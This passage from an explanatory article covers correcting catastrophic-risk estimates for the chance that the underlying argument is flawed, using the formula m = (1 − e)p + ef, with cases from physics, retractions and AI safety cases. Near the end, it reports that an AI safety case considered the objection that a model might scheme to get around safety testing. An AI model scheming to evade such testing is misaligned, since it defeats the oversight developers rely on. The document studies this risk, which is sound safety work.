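# Mixing a model's risk estimate with a fallback for the case that the model is wrong

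## The formula and the problem it answers

Risk analysts mostly estimate the probability of rare catastrophes by calculation, because there are few or no past cases to count. Astronomers use the law of gravity and the positions and speeds of asteroids to estimate the chance of a large impact. Physicists use theories of matter and the record of natural collisions in space to estimate the chance that a particle collider will destroy the Earth. The answers are often tiny, one in a billion or less. Readers easily overlook that each answer is the probability of the catastrophe provided that the theory, the description of the case and the arithmetic are all good enough for the purpose. Scientists make mistakes in all three, and the chance of a mistake can be many thousands of times larger than the calculated risk.

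A short formula from probability theory corrects a calculated risk for the chance that the calculation is wrong. It mixes the calculated figure with a second figure, for the case that the calculation is wrong, and weights the two by how likely each case is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied it to catastrophic risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), while they worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The *Journal of Risk Research* published the paper in 2010.

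### From conditional probability to the formula

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that something else holds. For example, a man who commutes by train might have a 2% chance of being late for work when the trains run on time. This is written P(late | trains on time), where the bar means "given". If the trains are delayed one morning in ten, and he is late on half of those mornings, then out of 1,000 mornings he is late on 18 of the 900 when the trains are on time and 50 of the 100 when they are delayed. His overall rate is 68 in 1,000, or 6.8%. An employer who heard only the correct 2% figure would underestimate how often he is late, because it leaves out the delayed mornings, which account for 50 of the 68 late arrivals.

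Let X be a catastrophe with its scope and time limit spelled out, for example "an asteroid impact kills more than a billion people before 2100". The model is the whole argument that yields a risk estimate for X, consisting of its theory, its picture of the case and its calculations. (Ord and colleagues call this whole "the argument" and use "model" only for the picture of the case.) A model is sound if it is adequate for the question, so that one can take its estimate of X at face value; otherwise it is flawed. A model can be adequate without being strictly true. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, but it is adequate for calculating the path of an asteroid, though not the orbit of an electron. A misprint in a footnote doesn't make a model flawed either, as long as the estimate of X comes out right.

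A decomposition is a kind of model that splits X into steps and multiplies the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is an example from the debate on AI catastrophe. Like any model's estimate, the product is conditional on the model being right.

The model is either sound or flawed and cannot be both, so X can happen in exactly two ways, and their probabilities add:

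P(X) = P(X and sound) + P(X and flawed)

By definition, P(X | sound) is P(X and sound) divided by P(sound). Multiply both sides of that definition by P(sound), and the first term above turns out to equal P(X | sound)P(sound). The same step for the flawed cases gives the second term:

P(X) = P(X | sound)P(sound) + P(X | flawed)P(flawed)

Textbooks call this the law of total probability, here with two cases. Four symbols shorten it.

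| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | model estimate | probability of X given that the model is sound |
| e | flaw probability | probability that the model is flawed |
| f | fallback estimate | probability of X given that the model is flawed |
| m | mixed estimate | overall probability of X |

Since P(sound) is 1 − e, the formula becomes

m = (1 − e)p + ef

The commuter's sum was the same one: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068.

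The formula is a theorem that follows from the definition of conditional probability and the rule that the probabilities of exclusive cases add. It needs no assumption about independence or past frequencies. Anyone who finds m absurd therefore has to say which of the three inputs they would change. All the figures must concern the same X, so a model estimate per year and a fallback estimate for the coming century can't be mixed until one of them is converted.

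Engineers meet the same distinction in safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow and whose sunny forecasts have failed one time in twenty. He can add that he is 95% confident in the forecast, where the 95% describes his forecasting process, not the weather. The paper expresses the overall belief that a system is safe as a function of the probability stated in the claim and the confidence in the argument for it, without specifying the function. The law of total probability supplies one, but it needs a third number, how often things go well when the argument fails. For example, a forecaster with a broken barometer will still be right on some days. Multiplying only the first two numbers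 would assume that harm is certain whenever the argument fails.

### One in a billion

The standard example comes from Ord and colleagues. Some scientists study a possible catastrophe and publish a report that puts its probability at one in a billion, so p = 10⁻⁹. The argument looks very solid, and a careful reader gives it one chance in a thousand of being flawed: e = 10⁻³. The reader also thinks the catastrophe highly unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and puts that at one in a thousand as well: f = 10⁻³. Then

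m = 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Whole numbers make it easier to see where the increase comes from. Imagine a trillion cases of exactly this kind:

| | Model sound | Model flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 999 billion | 1 billion |
| Chance of X in each | one in a billion | one in a thousand |
| Catastrophes to expect | 999 | 1,000,000 |

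Nearly all the catastrophes are in the right-hand column. If X did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had failed, rather than that the argument was sound and a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

Ord and colleagues also illustrate the point with a square. In the report's version, a thin black strip represents the probability of catastrophe and the rest is white. In the corrected version, the black and white areas narrow to make room for a grey area, whose width is the chance that the argument is flawed. The grey area contains an unknown amount of risk, and the fallback estimate is a judgment about how much of it to colour black.

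The inputs in the example are illustrative. Judging by the retraction rates the paper cites, one in a thousand for e is, if anything, too low. The value of f is a guess, and the mixed estimate depends heavily on it. If f were one in a billion, the mixed estimate would stay at one in a billion, but if f were one in ten, it would be one in ten thousand.

Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, applies the argument to law, using the Large Hadron Collider as his case. He writes that when an assessment gives a very low probability of disaster, the ceiling on the total risk depends mostly on the chance that the assessment is flawed. Since f cannot exceed 1, the mixed estimate cannot exceed p + e, which is about one in a thousand in the example above. The estimate itself is a thousand times lower because the reader in that example also thought f was small.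 Quoting e alone as the risk would ignore that judgment about f.

### When scientists call the catastrophe impossible

Some reports give no number and conclude that X cannot happen. Then p = 0, the first term drops out, and m = ef. With the same e and f as before, m is still one in a million, only about a tenth of one per cent lower than when p was one in a billion. The reader is not contradicting the scientists. He accepts their claim that X cannot happen if everything they rely on is right, but also allows for the chance that something they rely on is wrong. According to Ord and colleagues, verdicts of impossibility are quite frequent, so this case matters in practice.

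When p is zero, m can be zero only if e or f is also zero. Setting e to zero means claiming that the argument cannot be wrong, while setting f to zero means claiming that X could not happen even if the argument failed, which requires a second argument with its own chance of failure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning and the dangers of AI, argues against such claims in his blog essay *Infinite Certainty* (2008). A person's probabilities are well calibrated if the statements to which he gives 99% come true 99 times in 100. Being 99.99% sure of something therefore implies that one could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. Yudkowsky allows that "2 + 2 = 4" might deserve that much confidence, but he doubts that "53 is a prime number" does when he imagines 10,000 separate statements of that sort, each on a new subject and checked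 in a new way. Confidence of 99.9999% corresponds to about one error in a million statements, which would take about a year to make at one every 20 seconds, 16 hours a day. For one error in a billion, the statements would take about 950 years at the same pace. Yudkowsky also objects that once a person assigns a probability of exactly 1, no later evidence can change it.

This argument is a thought experiment, and Yudkowsky deliberately leaves the studies of calibration to a book chapter. Readers may well think he underestimates how sure we can be that 53 is prime, since checking it takes four short divisions. The argument is stronger against a long chain of physical reasoning, which has many more places to go wrong and no such quick check.

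The best-known version of the idea is in a December 2010 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He imagined that analysts at the polling site FiveThirtyEight build a model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning an election. Someone who knows nothing else about the election should be much less sure of the result, because errors happen more often than once in a billion times. A political scientist gets confused and writes a model that has nothing to do with reality, a programmer leaves a bug that ruins the results, or an employee switches the two candidates when putting the figures online. Alexander called the model's figure the internal level of confidence and the reader's figure the external one.

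In his example, X is the incumbent's defeat. Suppose the reader gives the model a 1% chance of being worthless, and in that case falls back on even odds, as Alexander does for an election one knows nothing about. The chance of defeat is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 0.5, or about one in 200, which is five million times the model's estimate.

Alexander concluded from this that an argument one trusts at 99% can lower one's probability for X by at most a factor of a hundred, however extreme the number inside it. This is because the second term, ef, is a hundredth of f, the probability one gave X before hearing the argument. He contrasted this with a creationist's calculation that puts the odds against a living cell assembling by chance at 10 to the power 4,478,296 to one. The arithmetic may be right for molecules that combine at random, but the creationist mistakenly took the result as the probability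 that life arose without a designer, adding nothing for the possibility that random assembly is the wrong model of how life began.

### Why no argument can include its own failure

Scientists can only partly account for e in their own report. They can offer two separate lines of reasoning for the same conclusion and allow for the failure of either, as Ord and colleagues encourage. But if they add a chapter that estimates the chance of a flaw in the rest of the report and mixes the numbers accordingly, that chapter may also be wrong, perhaps because it borrows an error rate from an unsuitable field. The new figure is therefore still a probability given that the enlarged report is sound. Correcting it takes a further argument from outside the report, and adding that argument to the report would raise the same problem again.

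David Hume described this regress in the eighteenth century, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that we ought to correct every judgment by a second one about our own reliability, based on "a kind of history" of the occasions when our understanding deceived us. The second judgment needs correcting in the same way, and so on without end, and each correction weakens the original belief. Hume concluded that if we followed reason alone, nothing would be left of any belief. A sceptic could use this against the mixed estimate and argue that if the doubts never end, no value of m is worth stating.

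Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, use the formula to answer Hume's regress. They point out that commentators have reconstructed the regress as a product, in which the probability of a belief is its probability given that one's reasoning is good, times the probability that the reasoning is good. A long enough product of such factors shrinks towards zero. The correct expression adds a second term for the case that the reasoning is bad but the belief is true anyway, and with that term the sum settles on a positive number. In their example, a belief at every level has a probability of 0.9 if the level above it holds and 0.5 if it does not. The probability starts at 0.9, falls to 0.86 with the next doubt and 0.844 with the one after, and converges to 5/6 as the doubts continue without end. Each correction is 0.4 times the size of the one before.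 If the two values are instead 0.8 and 0.3 and the starting probability is 0.5, the doubts raise the probability to 3/5. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, makes the more basic objection that reason does not oblige us to go on adding doubts at all.

Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning once to their own paper. They assume, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that their method is so flawed that a report's estimate should be taken at face value. For the one-in-a-billion report, the result is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is a tenth of what their method gives, but still a hundred times the published figure. This check addresses doubts about the method, but it doesn't help a reader who accepts the method and disagrees with an input. If that reader thinks f in the example should have been one in a trillion, the method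 would not give one in a million in the first place.

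## How likely it is that the model is flawed

Nobody has counted how often published estimates of catastrophic risk turn out to be wrong, and most can't be checked against events because the catastrophes are too rare. A value for e therefore has to come from error rates in other areas. Researchers have counted retracted papers, hospital dosing mistakes, measurements that disagree with one another, and confident judgements that proved wrong. The rates range from under one in ten thousand to well over one in ten, largely because researchers counted different things as errors.

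### What counts as a flaw

It is partly a choice how much an error must change the estimate of X before the model counts as flawed, but e and f must use the same threshold. Suppose 1,000 reports each put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, 300 of them contain a mistake, and in three of those the mistake is so serious that the true chance is one in a thousand. If only the serious mistakes count, e is 0.3% and f is one in a thousand, so ef is three in a million. If every mistake counts, e is 30%, but f drops to about one in 100,000 because 297 of the 300 faulty reports still give the right answer, so ef is again three in a million. Combining the e of 30% with the f of one in a thousand gives three in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. This error is easy to make because published error rates often include mistakes of every size.

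The precision a model needs depends on the question, so the same model can be sound for one question and flawed for another. Ord and colleagues give the example of climate modellers who want to know how emissions will affect the well-being of future generations. Their model has to get local temperature and rainfall right, while a less demanding question might need only global averages.

The probability that a model is flawed also depends on how strong a claim it is used to support. Barrett and colleagues describe two ways a company can try to show that its AI system is safe. It can claim that the system poses no cyber risk at all, or that the probability of harm above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage. The company can be more confident in the second claim, which is weaker, because fewer things would make it false. Similarly, a physicist who puts a risk below one in a million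 is less likely to be wrong than a colleague who uses the same evidence to put it below one in a trillion.

Some omissions are not errors. Suppose astronomers estimate the chance that an asteroid will kill more than a billion people this century, and their work is faultless. A reader who wants the chance that any object from space will do so also needs to know about comets. Comets are a scope gap, meaning a route to the catastrophe that the astronomers never claimed to cover. Treating the gap as a flaw would set e to 1 for the wider question and discard the good work on asteroids. It is better to apply the formula to asteroids alone, estimate the comet risk separately and add the two. If the mixed estimate for asteroids were one in a million and the comet risk two in a million, the total would be about three in a million. If the astronomers had claimed to cover every kind of impact and had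 forgotten comets, the omission would be a flaw and would belong in e.

### Theory, picture of the case and calculation

Ord and colleagues split an argument into three parts that can fail: the theory, the description of the case, and the calculations. In an asteroid study, the theory is Newton's law of gravity or general relativity. The description includes the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, and the choice of what to leave out, such as the asteroid's inner structure or the pull of other planets. The calculations then derive a probability from that description. Risk analysts more commonly distinguish uncertainty about the values of the inputs from uncertainty about the choice of model. Ord and colleagues find that distinction too crude for this purpose because it doesn't cover unnoticed arithmetic errors or the failure of a background theory.

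Let T stand for "the theory is adequate", M for "the picture of the case is adequate" and C for "the calculations are correct". The model is sound if all three hold, and the rules for conditional probability give

P(sound) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C | M, T)

Whether someone has done the sums correctly does not depend on whether the assumptions behind them were good, so Ord and colleagues shorten the last factor to P(C):

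e = 1 − P(T)P(M | T)P(C)

Each part has failed in famous cases. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, based on its temperature and the rate at which heat flows through rock. The accepted figure today is about 4.5 billion. His estimate left out the heat from radioactive decay, which was then undiscovered. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of theory, because the physics of the day had a gap that hardly anyone suspected. A geologist who left out radioactivity today would have the theory available but a bad picture of the case.

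The Castle Bravo nuclear test on 1 March 1954 is their main example of a bad picture. The bomb's designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their account of the reactions neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The designers were specialists in a hard science who knew how much was at stake, so the case counts against setting e close to zero because of the experts' credentials.

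Calculations fail for more mundane reasons, such as software errors. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because a piece of Lockheed Martin's control software used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Programmers used a search routine in Java's standard libraries for nine years before anyone found a bug that appears only when the routine searches very large lists. Such bugs matter especially in risk analysis, because analysts often run their software on extreme inputs that ordinary users never try.

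Kelvin's case also shows why the middle factor has to be P(M | T) and not P(M). His theory left out radioactivity, so any model of the Earth's heat based on it was bound to be inadequate too. Suppose a theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, and a model based on it has a 90% chance of being adequate if the theory is and no chance if it isn't. The probability that both are adequate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The model's overall chance of being adequate, P(M), is also 81%, so multiplying it by the theory's 90% would count the theory's failures twice and give 73%.

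C may not be independent of the other parts, since a rushed team may both leave something out of the model and make mistakes in the calculation. No matter how the failures overlap, e is at least as large as the largest of the three chances of failure and no larger than their sum. If the three were 0.5%, 1% and 0.2%, e would lie between 1% and 1.7%. Overlap can therefore change e by at most a factor of three, while the guesses for the separate parts can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

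### Retracted papers

*How many scientific papers should be retracted?* (Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known attempt to estimate a base rate for flaws from retractions, in which journals withdraw papers from the scientific record. According to Ord and colleagues, the study found that journals had retracted 6.3 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Because some journals come under closer scrutiny than others, it also used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal got as much scrutiny as those in the top tier.

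Retractions have risen steeply since then. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, analysed more than 107 million works published between 1992 and 2021, of which journals and conferences had retracted about 31,000. They grouped papers by publication year so that growth in the number of papers would not look like growth in the rate. Of the papers from 2021, 0.12% have been retracted, and the rate has doubled about every 5.6 years. They stopped at 2021 because retractions typically come about two years after publication. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens*, used a different database and found a rate of 0.11% for 2000 to 2024, but about 0.41% for papers published in 2022.

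The raw rate has thus climbed from far below Cokol and colleagues' range to its lower end. This does not show that their model was right, because the reasons for retraction have changed. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. Scientific American's *Misconduct and not error is the source of most retracted papers* describes a later analysis of 2,047 retracted papers in the life sciences, in which about 67% were retracted for misconduct and about 21% for honest error. The recent surge has more to do with organised fraud. Zhou and colleagues report that most retractions in 2023 involved fake peer review, and attribute about 2,300 others to paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale.

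Fraud of that kind has little bearing on a risk assessment by named physicists at a public laboratory. If honest errors account for a fifth of today's retractions, about 0.025% of papers, or one in 4,000, are retracted for honest error. The one-fifth share comes from the life sciences and the retraction rate covers all fields, so this estimate gives only the order of magnitude.

But journals fail to retract many flawed papers. As Ord and colleagues point out, a retraction requires a serious flaw that other scientists notice immediately. A University of Regensburg blog post, *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), estimates that 40% to over 80% of unretracted papers are unreliable. Those percentages cover the scientific literature as a whole, and many unreliable findings would not affect a calculated risk. Still, the gap between 0.1% and 40% shows that a retraction rate is a poor guide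 to how many papers are flawed, because the rate mostly depends on how hard people have looked for flaws and which kinds they looked for.

Zhou and colleagues found that retraction rates range from about 3 per 10,000 in the lowest field to 32 in electrical engineering and computer science, with physics close to the bottom. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, have fewer paper mills, or correct errors without formal retractions. A reader judging a physics argument can't tell from the retraction rate which of these explanations is right.

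### Slips in calculation

Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments or in scientific papers generally, so they used data on hospital drug errors. Error rates in drug charts ranged from 1.2% to 31% across several studies, with a median of about 5% of the doses given. Between 15% and 40% of these errors were in the size of the dose, which implies that staff got the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they had good reason to be careful because a wrong dose can kill. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to be better at arithmetic and to have more time for checking, but not to be many orders of magnitude more accurate. They consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate.

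Error rates on a hospital ward may differ greatly from those in physics papers. Nurses are interrupted and copy figures from other people's handwriting, while physicists can run a calculation twice, but the calculations in a risk assessment are also much harder than a drug dose. Ord and colleagues cite two audits that come closer to scientific work. One took a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found that about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, largely because of rounding and copying. The other examined spreadsheets in real use and found error rates of around 88%. Both audits count mistakes whether or not they changed a conclusion, so neither figure can serve as e without a guess at the share of mistakes that matter.

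### Measurements that disagree

Measurements of physical constants provide a sharper test, because experimenters publish an uncertainty with each measurement, and later experiments show whether the uncertainty was large enough. The uncertainty is like a model's own estimate of its risk, since it describes how far off the measurement could be if the experimenter has thought of everything.

Experimenters have long underestimated their own errors. Youden, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, noted that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by a large multiple of the error they had estimated. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, reviewed historical measurements and recommended values and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. They compared this to the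 overconfidence psychologists find in ordinary judgement.

The largest study of this kind is *Not Normal*, in which the physicist David Bailey (2016) collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. He included only quantities with at least five independent measurements. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. If experimenters judged their uncertainties well and errors followed the bell curve, about six in ten million pairs would give a result above 5.

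| Kind of measurement | Differ by more than 2 uncertainties | More than 5 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Expected from the bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically never |

For physical constants, large disagreements were more than 100,000 times as common as the bell curve implies. The row for constants covers only seven quantities, and one of them, Newton's gravitational constant, is notoriously hard to measure. Without it, extreme disagreements are rarer but still far more common than the bell curve implies.

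When two measurements differ by that much, at least one of them must have a problem. The share of problematic measurements is therefore at least about half the share of discordant pairs, which gives 1.2% in particle physics. Bailey kept results that scientists later withdrew or amended, because they were the best available when published. That suits this question, because someone reading a risk report today also reads it before anyone has found its mistakes.

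Bailey also describes how hard such problems are to foresee. For the first five years at LEP, a large particle collider near Geneva, nobody considered that local trains might affect measurements of the mass of the Z boson, a particle the machine produced. Better monitoring then revealed odd variations in the magnetic field, and physicists traced them to electric current leaking from a railway line into the machine. Collecting more data would not have removed the error, because it affected all the data alike.

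For a careful risk model, 1.2% may be too high or too low. It may be too high because a measurement with a tiny stated uncertainty can be off by five times that amount and still be accurate enough for most purposes. It may be too low because a risk model usually involves much more reasoning than one measurement, and no second laboratory will publish a rival value. A laboratory's good reputation helps only for some kinds of measurement. Bailey found that six leading national laboratories agreed much better than others on physical standards such as length and mass, but had nearly as many extreme disagreements as the rest on chemical analyses, such as the amount of mercury in salmon.

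### People who are nearly certain

Sometimes the only guide to e is the confidence of the people who made the model. In typical studies, when psychologists ask people for a range that should contain the true answer 98% of the time, the truth falls outside it 20% to 45% of the time. Subject experts are prone to the same mistake as lay people. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partner countries. He found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident, even though their profession gives them strong reasons to judge uncertainty accurately.

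Institutions have made similar mistakes with official figures. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, reports that NASA officially estimated one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches. Challenger exploded on the programme's twenty-fifth mission. If that estimate had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 launches would have been about one in 4,000. Plous also quotes a Ukrainian minister who, two months before the Chernobyl accident, put the odds of a nuclear meltdown at one in 10,000 years.

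Such stories give no rate of failure, because writers choose them for how badly the estimates failed. The experiments do give rates, but for questions that people answer alone and from memory, whereas several people have usually worked on a published risk calculation. Weather forecasters with several years' experience of stating probabilities are an exception. They are well calibrated, presumably in part because they learn the next day whether it rained. Someone who estimates the chance of a global catastrophe may never get such a correction. An author's high confidence is therefore weak evidence that e is small.

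### Long arguments

Small chances of error add up over a long argument. If an argument has n essential steps and each independently has a chance q of an error that matters, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When this chance is small, it is close to n times q.

| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
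| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |

Ord and colleagues use the middle figure of the top row for a collider safety argument of about 30 steps. The other figures show how fast e grows if the steps are less reliable. If their figure of one slip in a thousand simple calculations applies to each of 100 steps, and every slip matters, we should expect nearly one in ten such arguments to be flawed.

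The table depends heavily on what counts as a step. An author who spells out a proof in 60 lines instead of 20 makes it easier to check, yet a reader who multiplied the same error rate by the number of lines would trust the longer version less. Barrett and colleagues find this defect in a common way of scoring safety cases, in which adding any uncertain claim lowers the total, so a more thorough case can score worse than a sketchy one. The chance of error per step has to fall when someone divides the same reasoning into smaller steps. Errors may also share a cause, such as one wrong value used in ten places. The chance of at least one error is then lower than in the table, though the damage may be greater.

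A reader can combine the pieces into a rough value of e for a single report. Suppose it has 20 essential calculations, each with one chance in a thousand of a slip, and one slip in ten would matter for the result. The chance of a serious calculation error is then about 0.2%. Suppose the reader also gives the picture of the case a 1% chance of a serious omission and the theory a 0.5% chance of being inadequate. Then

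e = 1 − 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.998 ≈ 1.7%

Only the 0.2%, the smallest of the three figures, is based on anything like a measured rate. The other two are guesses. Castle Bravo and Kelvin show that such failures happen, but estimating a rate would also require a list of all the predictions in which the theory and the picture were good enough. Nobody keeps such a list, which would serve as the reference class, the set of similar past cases used to estimate a base rate. A reader who isn't sure whether to use 1% or 5% for the picture can calculate the mixed estimate with both.

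### A second argument

The best way to reduce e is to find a second argument for the same conclusion. If either argument is sound, the conclusion stands, so the whole fails only if both are flawed:

P(both flawed) = P(first flawed) × P(second flawed | first flawed)

Suppose two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Adding a second argument no better than the first therefore reduces e by a factor of 100.

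Now suppose that both arguments depend on the same assumption, which has a 0.5% chance of being false. Each has a further chance of about 0.5% of failing for reasons of its own, which brings each back to a total of 1%. If the assumption is false, both fail together. If it is true, which happens 99.5% of the time, both fail only when each has a flaw of its own:

P(both flawed) = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.5025%

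The second argument has only halved e. A third argument with the same assumption would bring e to just over 0.5%, and even a hundred could not bring it below 0.5%. With f at one in a thousand, adding the second argument would reduce ef, the second term of the formula, from 10 in a million to 0.1 in a million if the arguments were independent, but only to 5 in a million if they share the assumption. In either case, f must now be the probability of X given that both arguments are flawed, which may differ from its value when only the first is flawed.

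It is often hard to tell which of these two cases applies. In 2007 a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider exploded during a test because of a design error. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnets, said his staff were "dumbfounded" at having missed a simple balance of forces. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, they missed it in the design and again in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002. If each review had a one-in-ten chance of missing such an error, independently of the others, the chance that all four missed it would be one in 10,000. This could have been bad luck, but it is more likely that the reviews shared a blind spot. Perhaps the reviewers all checked the same drawings against the same checklist, or each review relied on the earlier ones.

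Bailey found that two measurements of the same quantity in physics are more likely to agree if they were published close together. He infers that physicists who work at around the same time share expectations or methods, and so may share blind spots, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. He did not find this effect in medical data. He also warns that some dependence between measurements always remains, because no one can completely change the apparatus, methods, theory and researchers from one to the next.

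Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently, and having others reach the same figure using different theories and models. Repeating a calculation guards against slips but not against a mistake in a theory that both teams accept. Using a different theory helps with that, as long as its assumptions really are different. They also suggest testing a model on smaller disasters that it predicts along with the large one. For example, an asteroid model also predicts how often small rocks hit the Earth, which astronomers can compare with the record. Agreement lowers e, except for the part that comes from errors affecting only the largest impacts.

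### Confidence in safety cases for AI systems

Engineers who write safety cases have developed rules for combining doubts about the parts of an argument. Barrett and colleagues applied one such approach, Assurance 2.0, to a safety case for an advanced AI system. The case is meant to show that the system cannot give much help to cyberattackers. One part is the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. That claim rests on three smaller ones: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and they shut the system down within one more day.

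For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these three claims confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, and also gave confidences to four background assumptions that the argument needs. Multiplying the seven figures, which treats the doubts as independent, gave 20% for the whole argument. They also calculated a lower limit that holds whether or not the doubts are independent, by adding up the doubts (10% for a claim with 90% confidence) and subtracting the total from 100%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the lower limit was zero.

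They also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in this one part of the safety case, which means that e is 5% in the formula. A developer who was equally sure of all seven components would need about 99.3% confidence in each, by either method. They thought such confidence would be extremely hard to reach for any of the claims. They also pointed out that a full safety case has many more components and that 95% may be too low where the possible harm is severe.

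The doubts in this example are unlikely to be independent, since the same staff and budget might support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. This overlap favours the developer because the argument needs every claim to hold, and failures that tend to occur together leave more cases in which nothing fails. Multiplying the claims' probabilities as if they were independent therefore makes the argument look worse than it is. When two arguments support the same conclusion, shared causes have the opposite effect, because failures that occur together remove the benefit of having a second argument. Whether shared causes should raise or lower e therefore depends on how the claims fit together.

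Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of language models to get confidence figures for the individual claims. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise, with language models as the experts. The panel judged eight possible objections to the safety case. It put seven at between 62% and 73% likely to hold, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around the safety testing, at 19%. Ten runs of the procedure gave similar answers, with a spread of 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues expected that further work on the safety case would resolve or weaken most of the objections.

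That consistency makes the procedure repeatable, but it is poor evidence that the answers are right, because the same models would make the same mistake ten times. Barrett and colleagues also tested the method on a selected set of forecasting questions, where it was better calibrated than the forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site. An objection to a safety case is a different sort of question, and we may never learn whether the 62% or the 73% was right.

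People who write a safety case for their own product have a motive to find it convincing, so Barrett and colleagues want other people to attack it, first inside the company and then outside. They mention external reviewers of a missile defence system who found a risk of accidental launch. Someone who helped attack the safety case said the reviewers found the risk partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

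Assurance 2.0 sorts the remaining doubts into three groups, which concern the logic, the evidence, and steps that are valid but do not fit the circumstances. Barrett and colleagues propose a fourth group for events outside the developer's control that affect safety. Some of these doubts are scope gaps. For example, an argument about what an AI system can do by itself may be sound but not cover what happens when criminals combine the system with tools that the developer has never seen. Checking the existing argument again does not reduce such a doubt, which calls for a separate estimate or for monitoring after release.

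Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, conclude that it may often be impossible to get reliable absolute figures for confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues largely agree, but they still recommend making the estimates, because a developer can use rough numbers to see which doubts lower overall confidence most and work on those first.

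## Choosing the estimate to fall back on

Error rates from hospitals, journals and laboratories give at least a rough idea of e. No similar data exist for the fallback estimate f, the probability of X given that the model is flawed. Ord and colleagues call f the hardest term in the formula to estimate.

One way to get at it is to imagine learning that the model is flawed and nothing more. Suppose engineers calculate that a dam has one chance in a million of failing in the next ten years, and a woman who lives below it gives their calculation a 1% chance of being flawed. A trustworthy colleague of the engineers rings her, tells her that the calculation contains a serious error, and hangs up before he can explain. The chance of failure she would then give the dam is her f. She still has everything else she knew about it, such as its age and whether the walls leak. There are at least six ways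 she could settle on a number, and they give very different answers. (All the figures for the dam are invented.)

### The belief held before the argument

She could return to what she believed before the engineers published anything. If she then gave the dam one chance in 5,000 of failing within ten years, the mixed estimate is

m = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 1/5,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

or three in a million.

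This rule is based on the idea that a worthless argument should leave a belief unchanged. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander (2010) extends his election example with a madman who hallucinates an angel announcing the same billion-to-one odds in the incumbent's favour. Someone who thought the race was even would still think so. It would be odd to adopt the angel's figure on the grounds that it is as likely to be too high as too low.

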